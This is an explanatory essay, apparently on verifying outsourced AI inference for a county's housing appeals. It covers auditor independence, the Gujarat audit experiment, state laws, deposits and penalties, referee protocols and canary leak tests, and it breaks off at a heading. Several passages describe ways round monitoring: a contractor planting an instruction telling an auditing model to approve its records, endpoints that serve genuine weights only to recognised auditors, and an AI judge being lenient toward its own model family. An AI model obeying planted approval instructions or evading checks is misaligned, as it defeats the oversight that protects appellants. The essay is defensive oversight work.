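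A clerk can check some findings without a rerun. For example, if the model reports that a letter on page 14 is missing from the recorded input, the clerk can compare the page with the input. A report that the model found nothing wrong is harder to verify.

Reproducing a verdict also does not make it correct. In Ferrara's test of stereotypes, a small judge from the Qwen family flagged far fewer of a Qwen model's answers than a judge from another company did, though both judges' verdicts could be reproducible. The county should therefore be wary of using one Qwen model to judge another, and a person should reread some of the summaries the auditor passed. If that person reads 100 chosen at random and finds no omissions, the share of passed summaries with omissions is probably below 3%. The contractor could also plant a sentence in its records telling the auditing model to approve them, so the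 auditor's instructions and test cases need protection from the company it is checking.

### Who should check the county's contractor

Suppose a full review of an appeal costs $200 and the software lets the county skip 700 reviews a month. If an audit in June finds that the contractor has used the wrong model since the start of January, the county may have to carry out 4,200 reviews at a cost of $840,000. Monthly spot checks could reveal the problem and cost only a few dollars to run, but a county official who never orders them could avoid the bill for the reviews without lying.

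The county therefore should not decide alone whether to look, which appeals to check or who sees the results. It can still keep the records, because it receives every answer, but it should send a hash of each record to an outside body on the same day. Otherwise it could drop an embarrassing file before the audit. The state auditor, or another public body that does not answer to the county, could then draw the monthly sample. That body would not need its own GPUs if it could hire a university or private laboratory to run the reference copy.

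Random checks rarely reach any particular appellant's case. A tenants' advice organisation could partly make up for this by nominating groups of cases for the auditor to sample and, with the appellant's consent, individual cases. It has a reason to find faults that the county would rather ignore, and it hears from many appellants, so it may notice that people with rent arrears keep losing. The auditor should report these results separately from the random sample, because including cases chosen on suspicion would exaggerate how often the contractor cheats.

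## How to keep the auditor honest

Even if the state auditor draws the monthly sample, a university or private laboratory still has to run the checks, and it can fail too. A laboratory that the contractor pays may lose its fee if it reports a fault or, if it has already been paid, may worry about not being hired again next year. An unskilled laboratory may load the wrong template and accuse an honest contractor, or set its threshold so loosely that a quantized model passes. Others will skip the work and invent a report that finds no fault. Where most operators are honest, most real audits find no fault either, so the invented report looks real and is usually correct. An auditor can also be corrupt, for instance by demanding money from an operator to withhold a bad report.

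An auditor can depend on the company it audits even if the company pays it no fee. In 2026 the research organisation METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California State Senate's news item *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. OpenAI could have made the work much harder by refusing the credits, though this doesn't show that METR softened its findings.

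### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested several remedies on environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure the factory's air and water pollution. Auditors needed new certification every two years, could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But factories paid about $480 for an audit that cost roughly $800 to do properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

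Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and chose about half at random for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat $900, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
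- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of factories under the old system, whose auditors did not expect the visits. Those auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 7% of factories over the limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors also reported 73% of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, where a factory looks compliant without looking suspiciously clean, but the colleges found only 19% in that band.

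The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors still placed 39% of particle readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory under the new system. Better auditors joining the new system therefore cannot explain the improvement.

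About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. The clear improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator mostly saved harsh penalties for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was below one and a half times the limit. The size of the effect also depends on a few extreme readings at factories under the old system. Capping them shrinks the estimate by between a third and a half, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were real.

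The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution at factories under the new system fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. This suggests the pay mattered, but something else could have caused the jump, because no group of factories in 2010 had the other three parts without accuracy pay.

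The parts of the reform probably also depend on one another. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business despite the back-checks, and auditors whom nobody monitors can take higher pay and keep inventing figures. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform costs $1,300 per factory and brings $7,300 in benefits. They also warn that the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

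### What carries over to AI operators

Random assignment and a central pool would work much the same way for AI. The state could charge every contractor a fee, pay the laboratories from the pooled fees and pick at random which laboratory checks each contractor.

Back-checks should work better here than they did for factory audits in Gujarat. There, the second reading came a median of ten days after the first, and a factory's emissions vary from day to day, so one discrepancy proved little. A second laboratory can rerun exactly the same AI answer as the first. With the same software and type of chip, it should get nearly the same Token-DiFR scores, so a large discrepancy means that one of the laboratories made a mistake or made something up. The factories also knew when their auditor was coming and could run cleaner that day, whereas the contractor cannot improve an answer that it has already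 delivered.

AI audits may lack other conditions that were present in Gujarat. Gujarat had numerical limits for each pollutant and a regulator that used its powers, cutting off the utilities of about one sample factory in ten in the year before the study. A truthful report on an AI contractor will change little if the county doesn't act on it. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the study. If only two laboratories in a state can run the tests, the contractor can guess which one it will get, and the state will hesitate to dismiss either.

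Cheating may also be much rarer than pollution. At factories under the old system, 44% of back-check readings exceeded the legal limit, so a false clean report was easy to expose. Suppose the contractor alters 0.5% of its answers, the laboratory has to check 66 answers a month, and the state back-checks 13 of those. The 13 will include an altered answer in only about 6% of months. In the other 94% of months, a laboratory that did no work and reported "no fault" every time would agree with the back-checks.

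### Making the audit itself checkable

The state can close part of that gap by requiring evidence as well as a verdict. The laboratory would submit the score of every token, along with its threshold, its software version and the hash of each record it checked. Even an honest answer usually has a few tokens that differ from the reference copy's choices. A laboratory that never ran the model wouldn't know where those tokens are, so a back-check of an honest answer would expose it. The laboratory can publish all this evidence, but not the appeals. An appellant's expert who lawfully holds a record can then repeat the check, and so can a contractor that believes the laboratory has wrongly accused it.

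The state should also stop the laboratory from choosing the cases. Once the state auditor holds the hashes of the month's 1,000 records, it can use a formula announced in advance to turn the next state lottery draw into 66 case numbers. Anyone can apply the formula and get the same list, so the laboratory cannot swap an awkward case for an easy one or keep drawing until the sample looks clean. If the state wants a separate sample of people with rent arrears, it must also define that group before the draw.

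Giving the same sample to two laboratories roughly doubles the cost, but it can reveal faults that neither found. Suppose both check all 1,000 answers. One finds $a=12$ altered answers, the other finds $b=10$, and $c=8$ appear on both lists. The second laboratory caught 8 of the first one's 12, which suggests that it catches two thirds of all altered answers. Since it found 10, the total is probably about

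$$N \approx \frac{ab}{c} = \frac{12 \times 10}{8} = 15.$$

The two lists together contain 14 answers, so there is probably one more that both laboratories missed. The estimate assumes that investigators have removed the false alarms and that the laboratories miss cases independently. If both use the same test with the same threshold, they will tend to miss the same subtle changes, and the estimate will be too low. Each laboratory should send the state a hash of its findings before it sees the other laboratory's findings, so that neither can copy them.

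### Estimating an auditor's miss rate with planted cases

The state can measure how much a laboratory misses by giving it cases whose answers the state already knows. Duflo and colleagues cite Rahman's (2012) theoretical argument for this, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. They considered back-checks a good substitute because pollution varies on its own. Where cheating is rare, the state has to create some test cases of cheating itself.

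Suppose the state auditor invents 250 appeals, so that no real person's case is at stake. It runs 200 of them properly through Qwen3.8-27B and alters the other 50, using a 4-bit copy for some and rewriting the score by hand in others. Over a year it mixes all 250 in with the real records. The laboratory flags 41 of the altered cases and 2 of the honest ones. Its estimated miss rate is

$$\frac{50-41}{50} = 18\%,$$

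and its estimated false alarm rate is 2 in 200, or 1%. The honest cases are necessary because a laboratory that flagged everything would otherwise get a perfect result.

The state can use the miss rate to correct the laboratory's findings. If investigators confirm 16 altered answers among the real appeals the laboratory checked, the true number in that sample is probably closer to 16 ÷ 0.82, or about 20. But 50 planted cases give only a rough estimate of the miss rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%. Even if the laboratory had caught all 50, its true miss rate could be as high as about 6%.

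A diligent laboratory could miss nine of 50 planted cases by chance. If the test catches 90% of such alterations when run properly, that laboratory will miss five on average, and nine or more about 6% of the time. A laboratory that skipped half its checks would miss about 27, which luck could not explain. After nine misses, the state should plant more cases before it punishes anyone.

The overall miss rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose that in 10 of the 50 altered cases, the state added a hidden instruction and left it out of the record. If all nine misses fall in that group, the laboratory caught every other kind of planted cheating but only one of the 10 hidden instructions. A miss rate also applies only to the kinds of cheating that the state thought to plant.

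To test auditors who can only send queries, the state can set up a dishonest endpoint of its own. It would rent a server, advertise Qwen3.8-27B at full precision under an invented company name, and serve a 4-bit copy. It could also program the endpoint to use the genuine weights whenever it recognises an auditor's account. The state could set up an honest endpoint in the same way to check whether the auditor makes false accusations.

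Planted cases work only if they look real. A laboratory that notices an unfamiliar file format or an implausible street address can check those cases carefully and neglect the rest. Planted cases also reveal little if a contractor has bribed the laboratory, because it could catch every planted case and still clear that contractor. The state can make such favouritism harder by removing contractors' names and mixing records from several of them, but a laboratory may still recognise a contractor by its instructions. Back-checks of the real records are a better defence against this favouritism.

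### What the new state laws require

Two California laws on AI auditors date from 9 September 2026. One sets up a public registry of auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or carry out a "covered" audit, one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

A registered auditor must not have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though reasonable pay for the audit does not count. It may not audit its own work. It may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months, and nobody taking part in the audit may seek a job there. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards.

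The audit report must disclose any material gaps in the auditor's access, much as Casper and colleagues recommended, and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the company it audited. Accountants may follow their profession's standards instead of many of these rules.

AB 1405 lets anyone report an auditor's misconduct to the state and bars auditors from punishing employees who do so. The state can remove an offender from the registry, after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem, and refer it to the Attorney General. AB 1405 sets no fines of its own. Registration is also weak evidence of skill, since auditors describe their own methods and the registry must include a statement that a listing is not an endorsement.

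The other law, set out in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff and manage their conflicts of interest. A company may pay a designated organisation market rates to assess it, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing organisations, considering factors such as false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. SB 813 does not require any company to hire one of these organisations.

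Illinois is the first state to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the act, SB 315, in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have financial interests in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on its findings (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

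None of the three laws requires an ordinary host of open-weight models to be audited. The Illinois act applies to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and only those with revenue above $500 million must be audited, according to Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and Latham & Watkins. A contractor that runs somebody else's weights has not trained such a model. Retraining Qwen3.8-27B on old appeals would not reach the threshold, because a model of that size would need about 600 trillion tokens of training text, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token.

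A host that also trains very large models could fall under the Illinois act, but the audit might not cover what it serves to customers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires such a company to follow a safety framework that covers matters like catastrophic risk and the theft of unreleased weights. California's AB 1405 would matter to a host only if another California law required controls that an auditor had to assess. A check on whether the contractor kept its promises to the county would probably not count as a covered audit, because those promises come from a contract.

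All three laws also let the audited company choose and pay its auditor, as Gujarat's old system did. The bans on result-based pay prohibit an explicit deal over one report, but an auditor can still hope to win repeat business by pleasing the company. Gujarat's old system limited how long an auditor could work for one factory and allowed the state to withdraw an auditor's certification, but auditors still misreported 29% of readings.

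### Market competition or public assignment

Supporters of competition can point out that auditors who must win customers have a reason to lower their costs and improve their tests. Customers can also pick a specialist, such as a laboratory that knows TEEs well. An official who assigns auditors might favour friends or set the fee too low to pay for real work. Reputation may also help, as Duflo and colleagues report some evidence that auditors known for accuracy charged higher prices even in Gujarat's old market.

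Competition does harm, however, when auditors compete for the business of the companies they audit. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also note that the American rating and audit markets have only a few large firms, and that although these firms should have a great deal of reputation to protect, their reports were not reliable without oversight.

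Competition therefore suits a buyer who wants the truth and can recognise it. A software company that spends heavily on hosted models loses money if a host substitutes a cheaper model, so it has good reason to hire a strict auditor. In the housing case, public assignment is better because neither the contractor nor the county can be relied on to want the truth, and the appellants have no say in choosing the auditor.

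The state can still make laboratories compete for a place on its list. Any laboratory could apply, and the state would publish each applicant's miss and false alarm rates on planted cases. It would then randomly assign contractors to the laboratories that met the standard, in proportion to how much work each laboratory could handle, as the Gujarat researchers did with factories. An assignment might last two or three years, because a laboratory needs time to learn a contractor's software. Any bonus should reward accuracy on planted cases, both altered and honest, because a bonus for each fault found would pay laboratories to accuse honest contractors.

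## Deposits, disputes and penalties that make cheating unprofitable

Accurate auditors deter a contractor only if getting caught costs it more than cheating saves. The county can arrange this by taking a deposit when the contract begins and keeping part of it whenever an auditor proves that the contractor cheated. The county then doesn't have to sue for the money or hope that the contractor can still pay.

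### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose that cheating saves an operator $g$ per answer. An auditor checks a share $q$ of the answers, and each check detects cheating with probability $d$, so the auditor catches any one altered answer with probability $qd$. The operator then loses the saving and pays a penalty $S$. On average, an altered answer earns it

$$(1-qd)g - qdS.$$

Cheating loses money when this is below zero, which means that

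$$S > \frac{g(1-qd)}{qd}.$$

If cheating saves $0.002 per answer and the auditor checks 1% of answers, catching 90% of the alterations among them, the penalty has to exceed about $0.22, or 110 times the saving. If the auditor catches only 10% of those alterations, as might happen with a subtle form of quantization, the penalty has to exceed about $2.

These sums are small because the saving on computing is small. If the contractor earned a $20 bonus for each appeal closed without a full review, the penalty would have to be about $2,200 with the same checks, or about $320 if the auditor checked 66 of every 1,000 appeals. The contractor may also have gains the county doesn't know about, such as secret payments from a landlords' association. The county should therefore base the penalty on the largest plausible gain rather than on the price of computing.

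The deposit has to be much larger than one penalty. An operator that alters a million answers before the first audit saves $2,000, so if it loses a deposit of only $200, it still gains $1,800. The deposit should at least equal everything the operator could gain before the auditor finishes checking.

The county can also reduce what an operator gains by cheating. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that paying by the token rewards an operator for overstating the token count. Paying by the character removes that reward, because the county can count the characters it receives.

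### What false alarms cost an honest operator

If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, the honest operator in the first example loses about two thousandths of a cent per answer. Because honest operators now lose money too, the penalty must rise to deter cheating, but only to about $0.223. The increase is larger for a weak test. If the test catches 10% of alterations and flags 1% of honest answers, the penalty must rise from $2 to about $2.22. No penalty can deter cheating if the test flags honest and altered answers equally often.

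False alarms are expensive when a single failed check forfeits the whole deposit. Suppose the contractor has deposited $10,000 and the auditor checks 10 of its 1,000 appeals each month. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, an honest contractor would lose $1,000 a month on average. Requiring a second failed check before any forfeit would cut this to $10, but only if false alarms on the two checks are independent.

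Operators also need a way to appeal. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for a network whose members check one another, pays an operator 6 points when the checkers accept its answer and takes 2 when they reject it. A rejected operator can pay 8 points to appeal to a larger panel. If the operator wins, it gets the 8 back and earns the usual 6. If it loses, it loses 10 in total. Appealing is therefore worthwhile only if the operator has a better than even chance of winning. As long as the larger panel is usually right, appeals will come from honest operators rather than dishonest ones.

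### Leaving with the deposit, or returning under a new name

A contractor that expects the auditor to catch it cheating may try to withdraw its deposit first. The county should therefore keep the deposit locked until the auditor has checked the contractor's last month of answers.

A contractor can weaken every penalty except the loss of its deposit by starting again under a new name. Suppose exclusion from public contracts would cost the contractor $50,000 in future profit, but founding a new company costs $1,000. If the county can't tell who owns the new company, exclusion deters no more than a $1,000 fine. The same applies to exclusion from a marketplace. The county can demand a larger deposit from newcomers, but this makes it harder for honest ones to enter.

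*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) identifies a weakness in systems that take only a share of the deposit each time. It studies networks that use restaking, in which cryptocurrency owners pledge coins that already secure one network to another as well. Suppose an operator deposits $1.11 and loses 20% of what remains whenever a checker catches it cheating. The first penalty is $0.22, just enough to deter it. The second is only $0.18, so cheating becomes profitable, and more so after each further penalty.

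Shang and colleagues applied their model to three networks, EigenAI, VeriLLM and Sertn, and estimated that a patient cheat could earn between 1.5% and 8.2% more than an honest operator. These figures look too high, because the researchers' own formula gives less than 2% with the checking rates and forfeits they list for deployed systems and the same assumed length of stay. A patient cheat can still profit, but the gain may be small.

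Taking the whole deposit would make cheating unprofitable, but it would also ruin honest operators after one false alarm. Shang and colleagues instead propose checking operators more often after suspicious signs, taking a larger share of the deposit from those with bad records, and releasing deposits gradually over 200 days. New operators would start under some suspicion, so that changing names does not fully clear a bad record. In a simulation where the basic forfeit was 20% of the deposit, operators that cheated and then left no longer made a clear profit, but those that stayed and kept cheating still gained about 3%. That gain disappeared when the basic forfeit rose to 30%.

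With their suggested settings, the mathematical guarantee covers only operators that cheat at a steady rate on at least a tenth of their answers, so it doesn't protect an appellant whose case is the only one altered. The county can solve the problem of the shrinking deposit more simply, by requiring the contractor to top it up before processing another appeal.

### Two operators and a referee

Before anyone forfeits a deposit, somebody has to decide who cheated. Rerunning the whole model would require hardware like the operator's, but refereed delegation lets a referee with a much weaker machine decide. The customer sends the same request to two operators and accepts the answer if they agree. If they disagree, the referee finds the first step where their computations diverged and recomputes only that step.

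Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted this method to neural networks. Most of them work at the company Gensyn AI. If two operators summarised the same appeal differently, the dispute would go as follows:

1. Each operator sends hashes of its intermediate results at regular intervals. The referee compares the two lists and narrows the dispute to a single step, such as the one where one operator's model wrote "sufficient" and the other's wrote "late".
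2. For that step, each operator sends one hash for every operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ.
3. Both operators reveal the details of that operation. If they disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee looks it up in the published design of the model. If they used different weights, the referee asks each for a short proof that its weights match the commitment, which only the honest one can give. If they agree on everything that went in but not on the result, the referee recomputes the operation.

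Swapping in a cheaper model is easy to expose because its weights do not match the commitment, so the referee can catch it without recomputing anything. When an operation does have to be recomputed, the referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model.

The method requires honest operators to get identical results, so Arun and colleagues wrote software that always does the additions in the same order. Llama-3.1-8B took 98% longer to run with this software on an A100 GPU, so two operators would together do about four times the work of one ordinary run. That is still far less than the forty times required by Solberg's cryptographic proofs. But the software supports only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU. At 32 bits, Qwen3.8-27B would take up 108 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of the largest GPU they tested.

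Verde guarantees the right answer if at least one operator is honest. If both operators send the same false answer, there is no dispute to resolve. If three dishonest operators send three different answers, the referee exposes two of them and accepts the third. Arun and colleagues warn that operators may collude or suffer the same fault because they rent machines in the same data centre. They do not settle how to pay operators for the duplicate work. Another drawback for the county is that a second company would receive each appellant's medical and financial details.

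*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another protocol with two competing servers. The number of rounds grows logarithmically with the computation's length, so doubling the length adds about one round.

### Answers that stand unless someone objects

Running every appeal twice is wasteful if most operators are honest. Under optimistic verification, an answer stands unless somebody challenges it before a deadline. *Game of Coding* (2026) explains that the parties to a dispute then search for their first point of disagreement, much as in Verde, because they already agree on everything before it.

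*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that allows for rounding differences, so operators can keep their usual hardware. The operator posts a commitment to its input and answer. Anyone who reruns the model and gets a result outside the tolerance can open a dispute, which freezes the operator's deposit. Once the parties have narrowed the dispute to one operation, either a calculation of the largest possible rounding error settles it or a small committee votes.

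The researchers tried to construct false results that would stay within the tolerance. No attempts succeeded against limits based on measured differences between GPUs, but up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B succeeded against the looser theoretical limits. Recording the necessary data slowed that model by 0.3%. The tests used 32-bit arithmetic, and the dispute system ran on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, where no real money was at stake.

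*EigenAI* (Ribeiro Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which rerunning a request on a specified type of GPU must give an identical result. The operator publishes an encrypted record of each request and answer, which anyone can question during a fixed period. In a light audit, a few randomly chosen checkers rerun the request, but they cannot impose a penalty. In a full challenge, a larger committee reruns it inside trusted execution environments (TEEs) and votes on whether the output matches. An operator that loses the vote forfeits part of its deposit.

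The deadline for challenges is a serious problem for appellants. *Fortytwo* (2025) gives seven days as a typical challenge period. The county could hold back payment for a week, but an appellant may not receive a decision letter until long after that. To protect appellants, the challenge period would have to start when the letter arrives, and the contractor's deposit would have to stay locked until the period ends.

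### Randomly chosen peers

*Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) proposes random checks that happen even if no one objects to a result. The method is designed for networks in which many independent operators run the same model. The network picks an operator at random to answer a request and, with a fixed probability $p$, picks a second operator to repeat the work. If their answers match, both receive the normal payment. If not, the other members vote on who was dishonest, and that operator pays a penalty.

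Let $C$ be the cost of producing an answer honestly, $R$ the payment for it, $S$ the penalty, and $r$ the share of operators that might collude with the first one. Honesty is the most profitable strategy for everyone if

$$p > \frac{C}{(1-r)(R+S)}.$$

If an answer costs $0.004 to produce and earns $0.006, and the penalty is $0.50, the network has to repeat about 0.9% of requests when a tenth of the operators collude and 1.6% when half do.

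The formula assumes that a dishonest answer never matches an honest one and that two honest answers always match. Zhang and Wang therefore require arithmetic that gives the same result on every machine. With ordinary software, the network would need a test that tolerates rounding differences, such as Token-DiFR.

Shang and colleagues describe EigenAI, VeriLLM and Sertn as deployed systems that combine deposits with random reruns. But they calculated the gains from cheating from published settings and simulations, not from deposits that operators had lost. Ribeiro Alves and colleagues also set out rules for forfeiting deposits but give no history of forfeits. According to *Fortytwo*, the optimistic network ORA has processed millions of answers without a successful attack. That claim is second-hand, and it would leave out any false answer that nobody challenged.

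### Why checkers stop checking

Suppose a checker spends $0.02 to repeat an answer and receives the whole $0.22 penalty when it exposes a cheat. If its test catches 90% of alterations, it breaks even only when operators alter about one answer in ten. When cheating is rarer than that, checkers lose money and stop checking, and cheating becomes profitable again. Zhang and Wang cite an earlier analysis which found that, for this reason, participants in most existing decentralised systems do best by cheating some of the time.

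Raising the reward for each discovery is expensive. If one answer in 1,000 is altered, a checker needs about $22 per discovery to cover its costs. Zhang and Wang instead have the network start checks automatically and pay for each one, whether or not it finds anything. This gives checkers a reason to copy the first operator's answer without doing the work, so Zhang and Wang's general design hides all results until every checker has finished. The network could also plant false answers, as the state would with its laboratories, and penalise checkers who approve them.

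VeriLLM takes 2 points from any checker that disagrees with the panel's verdict. This discourages invented results, but it also punishes a careful checker that notices something the others missed. *Fortytwo* describes optimistic systems in which challengers lose their own deposit if their challenge proves frivolous. That rule may also deter people who have a reasonable suspicion but little money.

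Another approach is to check less often until something looks wrong. In one example, Shang and colleagues found that checking more often when suspicious signs appeared cut the baseline rate needed from 37% of answers to 14.5%. The signs include unusual wording, changes in response time and disagreement between operators, but a contractor that rewrites one score by hand might trigger none of them.

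The county can avoid most of this problem if the state pays laboratories a flat fee, as in Gujarat, because the laboratories then earn the same each month whether or not anyone cheats.

### When operators and checkers collude

One company can run several operators under different names and have them approve each other's work. If a tenth of the operators collude, a single random checker will be an accomplice 10% of the time, but three random checkers will all be accomplices only 0.1% of the time. This calculation fails if the network can't identify which operators share an owner. Requiring a deposit for each name makes false names more expensive, but a rich company can still afford many.

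An operator can also bribe an independent checker. If it faces a $2,200 penalty, it would rationally pay almost that much for the checker's silence, so a larger penalty also makes larger bribes worthwhile. Zhang and Wang's design picks the checkers only after the operator has submitted its result, which leaves little time to arrange a bribe. The checker should also put up its own deposit, which it can lose if a later check exposes a false report.

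If a successful challenger received the whole forfeited deposit, an operator that expected to lose a case could get its money back by having an accomplice challenge it first. The rules should therefore send a substantial part of every forfeited deposit to someone other than the challenger.

Committees can also fail. EigenAI assumes that checkers holding at least two thirds of the pledged money are honest. Ribeiro Alves and colleagues write that one honest rerun is enough to detect fraud, but the committee's vote decides the penalty. Under the rule they describe, an operator loses unless two thirds of the committee confirm its answer, so a dishonest group with just over a third of the votes could make an honest operator forfeit its deposit.

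### Rewarding good service with future business

A customer can discipline operators without requiring deposits, by deciding who gets its future business. *Pay for The Second-Best Service* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models one customer choosing among several providers for a long series of requests. Each provider charges a public price per token but can secretly use a cheaper model or pad the bill. The customer announces its buying plan in advance and can judge how much each answer was worth.

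The plan has four phases. In the first, the customer sends a batch of requests to every provider and finds which offers the best value after price. In the second, the customer gives that provider most of the remaining requests, as long as the average value stays close to what the second-best provider offered in the first phase. In the third, the best provider gets another batch as a reward if it kept to that standard, and the other providers get a batch too. The fourth phase rewards all providers for honesty in the first. The customer checks nothing in the last two phases, when providers are assumed to use their cheapest model and charge for the longest possible answer.

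Cao and colleagues proved that providers can gain little by departing from this plan, and that the customer gets roughly the value of the second-best provider's honest service. They also proved that no plan of this kind can reliably get the customer more over a long series of requests. The best provider only needs to match its closest rival to keep the business, so it can take the rest of its advantage as profit.

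A simulation covered a million requests for solutions to a mathematical problem, with three providers that each had three models. The best provider earned most by following the plan. The customer got about a quarter less value from that provider than from a fully honest one, but far more than from one that cheated without restraint.

The assumptions are demanding. Providers must not collude, although Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the best two would have good reason to. Providers must also know in advance how well their models perform, and a more expensive model must always give the customer better value. The customer has to follow its own plan honestly and be able to judge the value of the answers. Judging them is easy for a mathematical problem with a known solution but hard for a summary of a housing appeal.

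The plan would also be unacceptable for appeals. With 12,000 appeals a year, three providers and the simulation's settings, more than a quarter of the appeals would fall in the two unchecked phases, when providers are expected to give their worst service. If the county valued closing files quickly, a provider could also win the county's business by giving appellants lower scores.

### Who receives the forfeited money

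A forfeited deposit compensates an injured person only if the rules require it. Under Zhang and Wang's rules, a customer who receives a false answer gets compensation that includes the fee and a third of the penalty. In the housing case, the customer is the county, so the appellant would get nothing.

Even if the appellant received the whole penalty, it might be far too small to compensate them, because the penalty needed to deter a contractor depends on what the contractor gains by cheating, not on the harm to the appellant. A penalty of $0.22 can deter a contractor from cheating to save a fraction of a cent, but a new review costs $200. The contract should therefore require the contractor to pay for a new review of every affected appeal, in addition to any penalty, and set the deposit high enough to cover a plausible number of reviews. A deposit of $10,000 would pay for only 50.

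## How customers and marketplaces can punish an operator

An operator that has put up no deposit can still lose customers, and it can lose many at once if a router stops sending it requests. OpenRouter removed three operators in November 2026 after the security company Dragos found that outsiders were reading prompts that customers expected the operators to keep private. The case involved broken promises about data and is not evidence that the operators substituted a different model.

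### Two million planted secrets

Between July and November 2026, a team led by HD Moore, the chief research officer of Dragos, sent nearly two million prompts to AI services. Hackaday (2026) reports that each prompt contained unique bait, such as a private web address, the name of a code repository or a working key to an empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. The team sent each piece of bait only once, to one operator, then watched for anyone who tried to use it.

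Security researchers call such bait a canary. If a planted web address ends in 20 random letters and digits, there are about 10³¹ possible endings, so nobody will find it by guessing. Anyone who opens it must have got it, directly or indirectly, from the one prompt that contained it, and the researchers can look up when and by which route they sent that prompt. Each prompt needs its own address, because using the same one in two prompts would leave two routes to investigate.

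Several companies may handle the same prompt, so one canary does not show which of them leaked it. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, Moore sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers and compared which routes led to someone using the canary. He also noticed that one operator had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model, and concluded that the thieves were copying requests as they entered that operator's systems.

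Intruders broke into at least three operators. At one they copied every request as it arrived. At two they stole requests that customers had marked for zero data retention, a setting under which the operator should not routinely store prompts or answers after processing them. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that the thieves took a couple of hundred AWS keys, tried some of them within hours and used them for tens of thousands of commands. Real customers' prompts went through the same systems, so the thieves almost certainly copied those too. Separately, resellers in one marketplace kept customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools, and someone later used the keys in those prompts.

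The researchers also found that someone was opening private links from more than half of the prompts sent to one Chinese developer's models. Moore later identified the developer as MiniMax, according to a Reuters story published in The Standard, *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*. The visits came from an internet connection in Singapore, two or three days after the prompts. They happened only when requests went to MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran its models independently. Someone opened the links in about two thirds of the prompts that customers had marked for no data collection or zero retention.

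MiniMax said its security system had stored links from messages and opened some to look for threats. It said it had not kept whole conversations and had stopped storing and opening the links. That could explain the visits from Singapore, because security software often opens links automatically. But it doesn't explain how one link reached a chat channel on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging service, where devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it weeks later. MiniMax did not address that link in its statement. Storing links for days, for any purpose, also conflicts with a request for zero retention.

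Canaries rarely lead to false accusations against a route, but they detect copying only if someone uses the bait. An operator that secretly stored every prompt and never used the bait would pass the test.

### How OpenRouter responded

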